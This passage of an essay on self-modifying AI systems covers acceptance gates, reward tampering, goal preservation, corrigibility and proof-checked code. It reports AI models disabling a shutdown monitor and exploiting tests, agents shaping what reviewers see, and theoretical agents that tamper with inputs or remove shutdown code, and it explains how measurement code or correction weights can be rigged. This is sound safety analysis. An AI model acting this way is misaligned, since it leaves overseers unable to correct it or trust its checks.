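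The operator, Ganesan, did change the kernel, rewriting its list of search strategies by hand after watching some of them fail. Two of the better results came in the sessions that followed. Calling a core fixed means only that the system itself can't change it, so the assessor also needs to know which people can.

Agents that search for solutions see a public score. If a task has hidden data, they never see their score on that data. For problems with an exact check, the two scores are the same, so hiding one is unnecessary. Hiding the data doesn't help if the scoring program is wrong. In one mode, an agent chooses the research problem and writes the scoring program. The kernel tests the program on cases with known answers, and a second agent tries to find wrong solutions that the program accepts.

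One of these agent-written scores passed every check but gave worse solutions higher values. The problem was to find a smaller sorting network, which is a fixed list of comparisons that sorts any 31 numbers. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent's scale gave 1 to a network with 186 comparisons and 0 to one with 175, so the record scored 5/11, or about 0.45, and a new record of 179 would have scored 4/11, or about 0.36. Because the system reports its highest-scoring solution, it would have left a new record unreported in its files. No agent found one. The checks had tested whether the program accepted the right networks, but not whether it ranked better ones higher.

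The system in *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also has no access to its graders, but it receives a little more information. It has two agents. One attempts software problems, and the other, the optimizer, studies the first agent's failures and edits its harness. The optimizer can also edit its own prompts, instructions, tools and notes, as well as its "hooks", pieces of code that run automatically at set points in its work. The language models' parameters, the final evaluation and the rule for choosing the best version stay fixed.

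That rule uses a set of validation tasks. The optimizer never sees their contents, but after each round it is told its overall accuracy and the numbers of the tasks its last edit fixed or broke. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback can make validation accuracy higher than accuracy on new tasks, so they report results on tasks that were not used in the process. VERSE's best harness solved 42.3% of 108 such tasks, against 39.2% for the best competing method, a difference of about three tasks. The gap was wider on 107 newer tasks in five programming languages, 37.7% against 29.3%.

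They also tested whether it helps to let an optimizer edit itself. An ordinary optimizer raised accuracy from 34.0% to 39.2%. A self-editing optimizer that couldn't try out changes before submitting them wrote untested lessons into its own instructions, and none of its later versions beat the starting harness on the validation tasks. With a tool for trying changes first, the self-editing optimizer reached 41.1%. Each setting had only one run, so these differences may not be reliable, but they are a reason to list notes and instructions among the writable parts, since a wrong note can affect every later change.

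### Review by other models

Ouroboros (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on review, while the other systems rely on scores. It is a coding agent that keeps its whole program in a repository, a store of files that records every change. To change itself, the agent submits an edit to a panel of language models, and the edit doesn't go in if the panel objects. The software takes a fingerprint of the edit before and after the review, so the agent can't get approval for one edit and save a different one.

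The repository includes the review code, and the owner chooses how much of the repository the agent can edit. In "light" mode, the agent can't edit it at all. In "advanced" mode, it can make ordinary edits but can't change the files that govern it. In "pro" mode, it can edit those too if the reviewers agree, so the reviewers can approve changes to how later reviews work. The agent can't change some controls in any mode, including the spending limit and an emergency stop that shuts down all its processes.

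The longest public trial is of an agent called Hope, which had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026 and had dealt with about 3,600 people. Users could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue. It made 1,085 self-modification commits (saved changes to its own code), nearly seven a day, so each version lasted about three and a half hours on average. That is enough time for about 210 one-minute tests, but showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests.

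The reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of proposed edits. That rate could result from strict reviewers or bad proposals, and it doesn't show how many bad edits got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues also warn that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent, since both are language models.

An agent can affect a review without editing the reviewer, as one of Hope's changes shows. Hope's in-depth reviews of its own code were failing because the material was too long for the model to read. Hope traced the fault and replaced the code that assembles the material with a version that prioritizes the files most connected to the rest of the program. Although this sounds like a good repair, code that selects files for review needs the same scrutiny as the reviewer, because a reviewer can flag problems only in the material it receives.

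An agent can also change its behavior indirectly by switching to a different provider's model. The switch can change what the agent refuses to do and how much it costs to run, without changing anything users can see. Ouroboros treats such a switch as a configuration change that people can audit.

The system's benchmark scores don't directly measure any of this. It solved 86.7% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, after an audit removed one success that had used a shortcut. This was the best reported result, but the researchers switched off self-modification for these runs and used frozen versions from a different line of development than Hope's. Hope's repository contains all the old versions of its code. An operator can restore them, but that wouldn't take back any of the 222,474 public messages Hope had handled.

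### A model that chooses its next training data

The systems above mostly change programs around a model. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model sets the tasks for its own training. The model learns to guide several agents across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. After each round of training, it reads a breakdown of its failures and fills in the settings for the next round. For each of eight map sizes, it chooses what share of the training examples use that size, how many holes the maps have, and how often an agent has to wait for another to pass.

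The first of these settings is a data weight because it sets how often the model trains on each map size. The other two determine what the tasks are like. The model chooses 24 numbers in all and writes no code. It can't change the reward or the evaluation tasks.

In one run, the model gave the largest maps 5% of the 4,000 examples in one round and 3% in the next, where an equal split would have given them 12.5%. It gave more to maps just below the limit of its ability, and this seems to have worked. On tests with three agents, the trained model found valid routes 51.7% of the time, against 40.4% for a model trained on fixed, randomly chosen settings. It also did better on the largest maps, at 32.0% against 19.3%, despite training on few of them.

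The researchers tried six ways of briefing the model and picked the one with the best results, so the advantage may be a little smaller than it looks. More information didn't always help. When they gave the model the full details of its reward and training method, it reached only 38.8%, slightly below the result from training on the fixed settings.

This system has almost no acceptance gate. Fixed code corrects any settings that break the rules, and the next round of training uses the result without comparing it to the old settings. The old settings are easy to restore, but restoring them doesn't undo what the model learned under the new ones, because each round starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Undoing that learning requires a copy of the model saved before the change.

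### Which of them write governing code

The table gives short answers to the five questions for each system.

| System | What it can write | Who proposes | Who accepts | What the proposer sees of the gate | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own program, except the step that suggests changes | A fixed step suggests, the agent writes | A fixed check that the new version runs and can edit code | Private tests and their results (on SWE-bench) | Archive of versions |
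| Hyperagents | Its own program, including the part that proposes changes | The agent | A fixed check that the new version runs | Results on training tasks, but not the final tests | Archive of versions |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, notes and its procedure for proposing changes | A language model | A fixed gate, or a person if the gain is very large | Public scores, but not hidden data | Version history |
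| VERSE | Another agent's harness and its own | A language model | Fixed selection by validation score; a safety check and test run for code it writes for itself | Accuracy and task numbers, but not the tasks | Selection can return to an earlier harness for the other agent |
| Ouroboros | Its own program, including the review code in one mode | The agent | A panel of language models | Reviewers' objections and the review code | Rollback to earlier code |
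| From Trainee to Trainer | 24 training settings | The model in training | A fixed check of the permitted values | Validation failures for each map size | Easy for settings; needs a saved copy for the model |

Ouroboros can write governing code because its program includes the review code, but only when its owner allows edits to the protected files. Hyperagents can write governing code only in a preliminary experiment, where they can change how the system chooses parents. In the main experiments, they rewrite the generator, and human-written code selects what to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites its generator and leaves selection to human-written code, but it can't edit the step that suggests improvements.

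The Infinity Machine and VERSE edit prompts, tools, notes and working procedures, including the instructions for proposing the next change. They do not edit the code that decides whether to keep that change. The Infinity Machine's agents sometimes write scoring programs, but these are used to select solutions, not changes to the agent. The model in *From Trainee to Trainer* sets data weights without writing code.

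None of the six systems writes code that sets the data weights for its own training. Five of them never change the language model's parameters, so they have no training data to weight. Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the script that trains its own model, but they left that for later because of the cost. AI companies already pay for such training, and their models help write the code for it.

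### What the laboratories have said

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides AI's role in building Claude, the company's family of models, into stages. People wrote the code for the first version themselves, then used chatbots for short snippets, then used agents that could write and edit whole files. Today, according to Anthropic, agents can run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The essay places the last stage, in which agents build and train models on their own, in the future.

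In their essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). They say that AI can't yet build its own successors without people directing each step, but that this could come soon. If it does, they write, each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

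Anthropic welcomes the possible benefits of such systems but warns that people could lose control of them, and that securing and monitoring them would matter much more. According to Axios, OpenAI had warned on its blog in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

The 80% figure is more useful for the second question, who proposes, than for the first, because it covers the company's whole codebase, and code for a website matters much less here than code that sets the mixture of training data. An assessor would want a separate figure for governing code, and would also want to know whether the Claude that writes this code can read the tests its successor will face.

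Practice varies on who accepts the changes. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code now merge their work either with a person reviewing each step or "nearly autonomously". A reviewer can ask why a change gives one kind of data twice the weight, whereas nearly autonomous merging relies mostly on whatever automatic checks the code has to pass. Even where people review every change, eight times as much code means that each line gets an eighth of the attention, unless the company has added reviewers or found a faster way to review.

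## Stating requirements that survive a change of weights

A person or program reviewing a change needs a requirement to check it against. For most machine-learning systems, the obvious requirement is that the system scores well on its objective, the quantity that training or planning is meant to maximize. This is reasonable while people set the objective, but it rules nothing out once the system can set the objective itself.

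If the delivery robot replaces its route formula with "value = 1", every route gets the top score and the robot can drive anywhere. A reviewer would probably notice that, but the same requirement also allows changes that are much harder to see. When w goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the robot switches from the safe route to the fast one, but someone watching only the score would miss the switch because the chosen route's value is 0.70 both times.

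A requirement that survives reweighting has to refer to something the system doesn't set, such as the original safety scores or the number of collisions.

### How reweighting changes a detector

Suppose a program reads medical scans. It estimates the probability p that a patient has a disease, then either flags the scan for a doctor or lets it pass. A false alarm costs FP, a miss costs FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × FP, and passing has an expected cost of p × FN, so flagging is at least as good whenever

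p ≥ FP / (FP + FN)

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive this threshold from the rule that a classifier should choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. Say a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, and the system then cuts the cost of a miss to 3. For a scan with p = 0.20, the calculation goes like this:

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of passing | Decision |
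|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Flag |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Pass |

The probability estimate is the same in both rows, and the detector minimises its expected loss in each. But among 1,000 patients with scans like this one, about 200 have the disease, and the first version flags all of them while the second misses them all.

The best decisions depend only on the ratio of the two costs, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change which decisions are best (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). So the system could also reach a threshold of 0.25 by leaving the cost of a miss at 9 and raising the cost of a false alarm to 3. An assessor who monitored only the cost of a miss wouldn't notice the change.

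The system can get the same result by changing data weights instead of either cost. Ling and Sheng explain that class proportions and error costs are interchangeable, so doubling the proportion of sick patients in the training data has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. Suppose a detector always flags scans at an estimated probability of 0.5. To make it act as if misses cost nine times as much as false alarms, its developers can give each healthy example a weight of 1/9. This weighting changes the odds for a scan with a true probability of 0.20 from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, so the detector estimates 0.69 and flags it. If the system raises the weight on healthy examples to 1/3, the odds become 3 to 4, the estimate falls to 0.43, and the detector no longer flags the scan.

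Real learning methods don't always respond this neatly. Elkan argues that changing the balance of examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the data as they are, then calculating decisions from the costs. This also helps an assessor, who can check a threshold much faster than a mixture of training data.

Requiring the detector to flag every scan with a probability of 0.10 or more is not enough, because the detector estimates that probability itself. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, states that the threshold can safely be set straight from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. (In a calibrated model, for example, about 20% of the cases put at 0.20 turn out to be positive.) Retraining can break the calibration.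 If the retrained detector puts our scan at 0.09, it can let the scan pass without violating the requirement.

A requirement about outcomes is harder to get around. For example, people could keep a sealed set of scans from patients whose diagnoses they know, and require the detector to flag at least 95% of the sick patients and at most 30% of the healthy ones. The second figure is necessary because a detector that flagged everybody would meet the first. Neither figure is defined in terms of the weights, so both mean the same thing after any reweighting.

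### Penalties, ranges and invariants

There are three common ways to state a safety requirement. Suppose an action would bring a gain of 10 and do 2 units of harm.

A penalty puts the harm inside the objective, as in

value = gain − c × harm

where c is the penalty weight. At c = 6 the action is worth −2, so the system won't take it. At c = 4 it is worth 2, so the system will.

A permitted range keeps the penalty but limits its weight, for example by requiring c to be at least 6, which prevents the change from 6 to 4. But the range does not limit total harm, because a large enough gain can outweigh any amount of it. At c = 6, an action with a gain of 20 and the same 2 units of harm scores 8, so the system takes it. The system can also double all its estimates of gain, which has the same effect on its choices as halving c.

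An invariant is a property that must hold in every version of the system. One invariant here could be that the system never takes an action with more than 1 unit of harm, and a check outside the objective could enforce it.

| Requirement | Gain 10, c = 6 | Gain 10, system tries c = 4 | Gain 20, c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Forbids the action | Allows the action | Allows the action |
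| Penalty with c at least 6 | Forbids the action | Rejects the new weight | Allows the action |
| Harm at most 1, checked outside | Forbids the action | Forbids the action | Forbids the action |

Ranges are still useful when the code that uses the weight is fixed, as with the limits on the flight controller in the FAA's study, but they need fixed endpoints. A rule that no single update may cut a weight by more than 5% would let the detector's weight on a miss fall from 9 to below 3 in 22 updates.

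Invariants have drawbacks too. This one forbids an action with a gain of 2,000 and a harm of 1.01, but it allows a hundred actions with a harm of 0.9 each, so it may need a second limit on total harm. A penalty handles both cases more sensibly, so it makes sense to keep one in the objective for harms that people are willing to trade for gains. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a similar distinction in *Position*, recommending penalties for preferences, and constraints (stated limits) for requirements that aren't negotiable.

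Part of their argument is that a stated limit on harm makes developers more accountable, because anybody can see that raising it relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. The problem is presumably worse when a system tunes itself every night and nobody expects its weights to stay the same.

Another part is mathematical, because a penalty weight sets a trade-off and sometimes no trade-off gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues use the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c × sin x, no value of c gives π/6. Every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which makes cos x as large as it can be.

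They prefer methods that work towards the limit directly. One of these, the Lagrangian approach, still uses a weight but adjusts it during training:

new weight = old weight + step size × (measured level − permitted level)

with the weight never going below zero. The weight rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it has room to spare. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed penalty weights, and none came out at 70%: the 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The Lagrangian approach reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, and its classifier was 84% accurate, against 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. (They admit that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.)

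So an assessor shouldn't simply require the weights to stay fixed. The weight in this experiment changed throughout training, which is how the classifier came to meet a constant requirement. But the method works towards the limit only on the training data. As Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a model can meet the limit there and break it on new data. Somebody therefore still has to check the finished system from outside. For some programs, that check can be a formal contract on the outputs, an invariant precise enough to prove.

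### Who measures the harm

An outside rule that limits harm to 1 unit depends on code that measures the harm. Suppose the system can rewrite that code, and a new version divides every measurement by four. An action that does 2 units of harm now measures 0.5, so it passes the check and the system takes it, even though the rule's wording hasn't changed and the check still runs on every action.

Keeping the measuring code fixed doesn't help if the system controls what goes into it, as the robot controls its delivery log. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Its running example is an agent that gets a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses a point for each rock. The agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the scoring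 program so that rocks count as diamonds. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but gives it false information about what is in the goal area.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied the second problem in theory by placing what they call a delusion box between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. They considered four idealised agents that always choose the best action by their own standards. One maximises reward, one pursues a goal, one tries to predict its observations, and one tries to learn as much as possible.

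The first three all use the box. The reward agent sets its reward to the maximum of 1, the goal agent produces the observations that count as success, and the prediction agent feeds itself something easy to predict. For the reward agent, Ring and Orseau calculate that it will start no later than when its estimated probability that the box exists goes above

1 / (2 − r)

where r is the average reward it expects without the box. At r = 0.5, this is about 67%. At r = 0.9, it is about 91%, since an agent that is already doing well has less to gain from cheating. The learning agent doesn't keep using the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it wrote itself.

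Nobody could build these agents exactly as described, because no computer could carry out their calculations, but the three that cheat have goals much like the ones engineers give real systems. A requirement should therefore specify where its measurements come from as well as its limits. For example, "no more than one collision per 10,000 deliveries" is incomplete without a clause such as "counting every report from customers, the police and a sensor that the robot can't write to."

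### Agents that can change their own goals

There may be less cause for worry if capable systems tend to preserve their own objectives. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to do so, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions share it.

This isn't true of every agent. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) asked whether agents that can modify their own code would ever do so to their own detriment. They introduced a test called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered more reward than it could get any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. An agent that maximises utility, a number measuring how well things have gone by its own goal, would accept.

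Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would keep its goal. In their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and can also choose the utility function it will have at the next step. It picks whatever gives the highest expected total of future utility, with later utility counting for less. The result depends on which utility function it uses to score the future, and on whether it predicts how the change will affect its own behaviour. They compare three agents:

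- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its changed self will act.

Suppose the detector is such an agent and is considering whether to cut the loss for a miss from 9 to 3. With the old losses, it will flag the scan with p = 0.20, at an expected loss of 0.8. With the new losses, it will let the scan pass. The realistic agent evaluates letting the scan pass using the current loss for a miss, gets 1.8, and keeps the old losses. The hedonistic agent uses the new loss, gets 0.6, and makes the change. It would do better still by setting both losses to zero. The ignorant agent expects to flag the scan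 either way, so it sees no difference and may make the change by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. The hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that gives everything the top score. They give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its own goal with "return 1". A realistic agent wouldn't do this, because it still scores the future by its current goal of winning at chess, and its changed self would have no reason to win.

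Under the theorem about realistic agents, if the first version chooses optimally, every later version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original utility function. This holds because if a possible successor would act worse than the present version, by the present utility function, in some situation that might come up next, keeping the present version has a higher expected value. An agent that chooses optimally therefore won't choose that successor. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to run faster.

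This result is real but depends on demanding conditions. The agent has to know what its changes will do, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax. Current systems don't meet it. VERSE's self-editing optimizer, for example, did badly when it couldn't try out its changes first. It is also hard for an agent to reason about a successor as capable as itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that the agent's rules for approving changes may be so loose that they allow obviously bad ones, or so weak that they can't approve obviously good ones.

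The agent also has to score the future by its current utility function. Systems that learn from reward often don't, because they try to get a high reward at each step, whatever code produces that reward. Everitt and colleagues expect such agents to have an incentive to modify themselves. The theorem also assumes that an agent's observations don't depend on the changes it makes to itself.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only situations that the agent gets into. A later version may act badly in situations that its predecessors expected never to reach, so a tester who creates one may see behaviour that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its inputs. The realistic chess agent, for example, might leave its goal alone but alter the chessboard program to report wins.

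The biggest gap for an assessor is that the theorem protects only the utility function. LessWrong's *Convergent self-modification* gives the example of an agent that wants only to make paperclips and has a shutdown procedure in its code. Shutting down would mean fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to remove the procedure. An invariant outside the objective is just as vulnerable. There are good arguments for keeping it outside, but the agent's interest in preserving its goal won't protect it, so it has to be in the fixed core.

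An assessor can get some of the benefit of a realistic agent without having one. The acceptance gate can score every proposed version with the original objective, stored where the system can't change it. In the example, the gate would score the new detector's decision using the original loss of 9 for a miss, calculate that the expected loss had risen from 0.8 to 1.8, and reject the change. This works even if the system that proposed the change is hedonistic, ignorant or nothing like an agent.

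### When the fixed requirement is wrong

All of this assumes that the original requirement should be kept, which may be wrong. Doctors may have set the penalty for a miss at 9 when late treatment usually failed, and a new drug may since have made late treatment nearly as good as early treatment. Then 3 may be the better figure, and a gate that enforces 9 will send thousands of healthy people for tests they don't need. The detector would pass verification against the old requirement but fail validation, because that requirement no longer fits patients' needs.

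Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons to change an AI agent's goal: people specified it wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or people now want something else. An example of the first is training a chatbot to win users' approval and getting one that flatters them. A system with a fixed goal would be stuck with all of these problems. The realistic agent would resist any correction to a bad utility function for the same reason it protects a good one.

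The solution is to let people, but not the system, change the requirements. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a signed stack of goals with five layers. From the top, they are a safety constitution, the founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement goal that the agent derives from experience, and the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but can't override it. The agent can adopt a new subgoal on its own only if the subgoal stays within the existing goals, adds no permissions, has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The owner must approve changes to the mission, the privacy policy or the limit on the agent's autonomy.

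This arrangement is sensible, but "narrow" needs a definition for each requirement. If the detector raises the penalty for a miss from 9 to 12, it will miss fewer sick patients but falsely flag more healthy ones, so it is unclear whether the change counts as narrowing. The proposal also calls the safety constitution immutable. That should mean that the system can't change it but people can, because the people who write safety constitutions make mistakes.

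Preventing a system from changing its requirements doesn't stop it from interfering with the people who can change them. For instance, it could hide behaviour that would make them want a change. Hudson tries to remove the incentive to do this. Roughly, the method lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. If the agent accepts, it gets the reward it would have received had it refused, plus a small bonus.

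Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching a target, but the direct route has a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown request. Taking a detour to disable the requests loses it 1 point. Under the original goal, going direct and accepting shutdown is worth 5, the detour is worth 9, and going direct while refusing shutdown is worth 10. Under the new goal, the agent gets the value that each route would have if it refused, plus 0.1 if it actually accepts. Going direct and accepting is now worth 10.1, more than any other option. The reward covers only the present choice and arrives before the agent acts, so the agent gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

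Hudson tested a simple version on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the new one. With the new goal, they still exploited the tests about 92% of the time. The new goal made the models accept correction but did not improve their behavior before they were corrected, so it cannot replace good requirements.

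It also matters who can send the corrections. Hudson warns that somebody could use an update channel to turn a system from broadly useful goals to their own. An assessor should therefore list the people who can revise the requirements, and might want at least two of them to sign each revision.

Finally, a correction has to have an effect once the system accepts it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent which can change how it learns, or which edits it accepts, can keep performing well while later corrections have less and less effect. Low data weights could cause this. Suppose doctors find 500 scans that the detector got wrong and add them to its training data with the right answers. If the system gives each one a weight of 0.01, together they count for as much as five ordinary scans. The system has accepted the doctors' update through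 the proper channel, but it will probably keep making the same mistakes. Setting a minimum weight for human corrections in the fixed core, relative to the weight of ordinary examples, would prevent this.

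## Proving new code safe before it runs

A requirement in the fixed core has no effect unless something checks new code against it, and the strictest check is a proof. People write the requirement in a formal language and build a small program that checks whether proofs are valid. After an authority certifies this checker once, every change the system proposes must include a proof that the new code meets the requirement. The acceptance gate lets the change through only if the proof passes the checker.

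Proving code safe before it runs works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. A language model can generate ten thousand guesses, and the checker will still reject every invalid one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker may reject safe code that comes without a proof.

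### The Gödel machine

The most ambitious design of this sort, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is an ideal problem solver that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. The machine must first prove that a rewrite is worth making.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. It also has a list of axioms, which are statements that its proofs can use without proving them. The axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the rewards, whatever people know about the environment, the machine's own initial code, and the utility function that it should maximise. The search goes like this:

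1. The searcher runs many short programs that try to build proofs. They can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording something they have read from the machine's memory, so they can't slip in a false step.
2. These programs can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's code.
3. A check looks at the last line of the proof. It has to state that switching to the replacement at a certain time gives higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
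4. If it does, and that time hasn't passed, the machine hands control to the replacement, which can rewrite all of the software.

Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find something else. Carrying on with the present code includes carrying on with the search, and therefore includes any better replacement that the search would find later. If waiting were worth more, the statement in step 3 would be false. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. (Strictly, they also need to be true, since a consistent set of axioms can still prove false statements.)

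The proof is about utility, so it covers safety only as far as the utility function does. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, the machine can change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one. But it can also delete the proof searcher that checks its changes. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, so it may delete the searcher to save time. An assessor who certifies the searcher therefore can't assume that the machine will keep it.

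The search is also impossibly slow in its basic form. Each proof-building program gets a share of the time that shrinks with its length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁴. Schmidhuber shows that the search is as fast as any other up to a constant factor, but in this example the constant is about 10³⁴. The machine could in principle find a way to speed up its search, though it would have to find the first improvement by the slow method.

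Later systems named after the Gödel machine don't require a proof before changing their code. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its new versions on coding tasks instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, also uses coding agents that edit their own code. It reports that an agent's coding score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. A Gödel machine would have had to prove something like that potential.

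### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) made a more modest proposal that turned out to be far more practical. It aimed to let a computer run a stranger's program without having to trust whoever wrote it.

The computer's owner publishes a safety policy that states what a program may do and what must be true when it starts and finishes. A fixed procedure turns the program into a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula can be proved, the program obeys the policy. The program's supplier, who is a stranger to the owner, proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The owner's computer works out the formula again from the program it received and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the computer can run the program any number of times without further checks.

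The procedure works backwards through the code. Suppose the policy requires w ≤ 0.55 at the end, and the last instruction sets w to half of v. Then v must be at most 1.1 just before that instruction. If the instruction before it sets v to 1, the condition becomes 1 ≤ 1.1, which is true. Loops are harder because the programmer has to supply a statement that stays true on every pass.

The owner's computer derives the formula from the program itself, so nobody can pass off a proof about a different program. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the resulting program is still safe.

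Necula tried attaching safety proofs to packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and pick out the network traffic an application wants. The usual way to make filters safe was to write them in a restricted language and run them in an interpreter that checked every memory access. Filters with proofs needed no such checks and ran ten times faster.

Another example was a hand-written routine that adds up a list of numbers. The proof shows that the routine reads only the memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, the result is an integer. It does not show that the integer is the correct sum, so a routine that returned 7 for every list would satisfy the same policy.

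The owner has to trust the policy, the procedure that produces the formula, and the proof checker. Necula estimates that a simple version of the checker's core takes only a couple of pages of code, so people can read all of it.

In a self-modifying system, the generator takes the place of the stranger and the acceptance gate takes the place of the owner's computer. The argument holds even if the generator is dishonest or incompetent, or has changed. This is a big advantage over relying on a track record, which no longer applies once the system rewrites its generator.

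The hard part was finding the proofs. Necula used a very simple automatic prover and doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size. One suggestion for making proofs easier was to let the programmer add run-time checks in strategic places. For example, it is easy to prove that a program never reads past the end of a list if the program checks that each position is within the list before reading it.

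### Programs that overwrite their own instructions

Proof-carrying code, like most methods for proving things about programs, assumes that the program doesn't change after the check. But a real computer keeps instructions in the same memory as data, and a running program can overwrite its own instructions.

In 2007 Cai, Shao and Vaynberg, at Yale, published a logic that drops this assumption and treats instructions as ordinary data. For example, a program might write the instruction "set w to 0.5" at address 100 and then jump there. To prove the jump safe, one has to prove which instruction will be at address 100 when the jump happens, regardless of what was there at the start, and that this instruction is safe to run.

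Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's logic for verifying self-modifying code divides memory into regions that don't overlap, so a proof about one region still holds after the program changes another. Without this division, any change to memory could invalidate every earlier proof, which would make verification unmanageable. They proved the logic sound in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, and used it to certify a series of realistic examples.

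The logic assumes a model of the processor. A real processor may differ from a simple model by briefly using an old copy of an instruction that the program has replaced. Whoever writes the proof must also be able to describe the code that the program will write. That is reasonable for the code that starts an operating system, but nobody can describe in advance what a language model will write next month. The program would have to check that new code before jumping to it, as in proof-carrying code.

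Tools for such proofs are still at an early stage. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* presents an analyser, proved correct in Coq, that can automatically prove several of the 2007 test programs memory-safe. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends a tool for proofs about real machine code, but so far offers only one verified toy example and a sketch for a hot patcher, a program that repairs running software.

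Most self-improving agents don't need special proof methods for code that changes while it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, writes a new version of its program and then starts it. Ordinary proof methods apply if nothing changes that version while it runs.

### A contract for one weight

A requirement on a single function is called a contract. It has a precondition, which the function can rely on, and a postcondition, which it must ensure. Suppose a function sets the delivery robot's weight w from the number of late deliveries among the last 100:

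- **Precondition:** late is a whole number from 0 to 100.
- **Postcondition:** 0 ≤ w ≤ 0.55.

The original route formula picks the safe route whenever w is in this range, so anyone who knows the contract can prove that the robot takes that route, without knowing how the function chooses w. The robot can now rewrite the function, and a checker that knows arithmetic decides which versions to admit:

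| New version | Admitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 is in the range |
| w = late / 200 | Yes | late is at most 100, so w is at most 0.5 |
| w = late / 100 | No | 56 late deliveries give 0.56 |
| w = min(late / 100, 0.55) | Yes | The last step imposes the ceiling |
| w = min(max(m, 0), 0.55), where m is any number a language model suggests | Yes | The bounds hold for every m |
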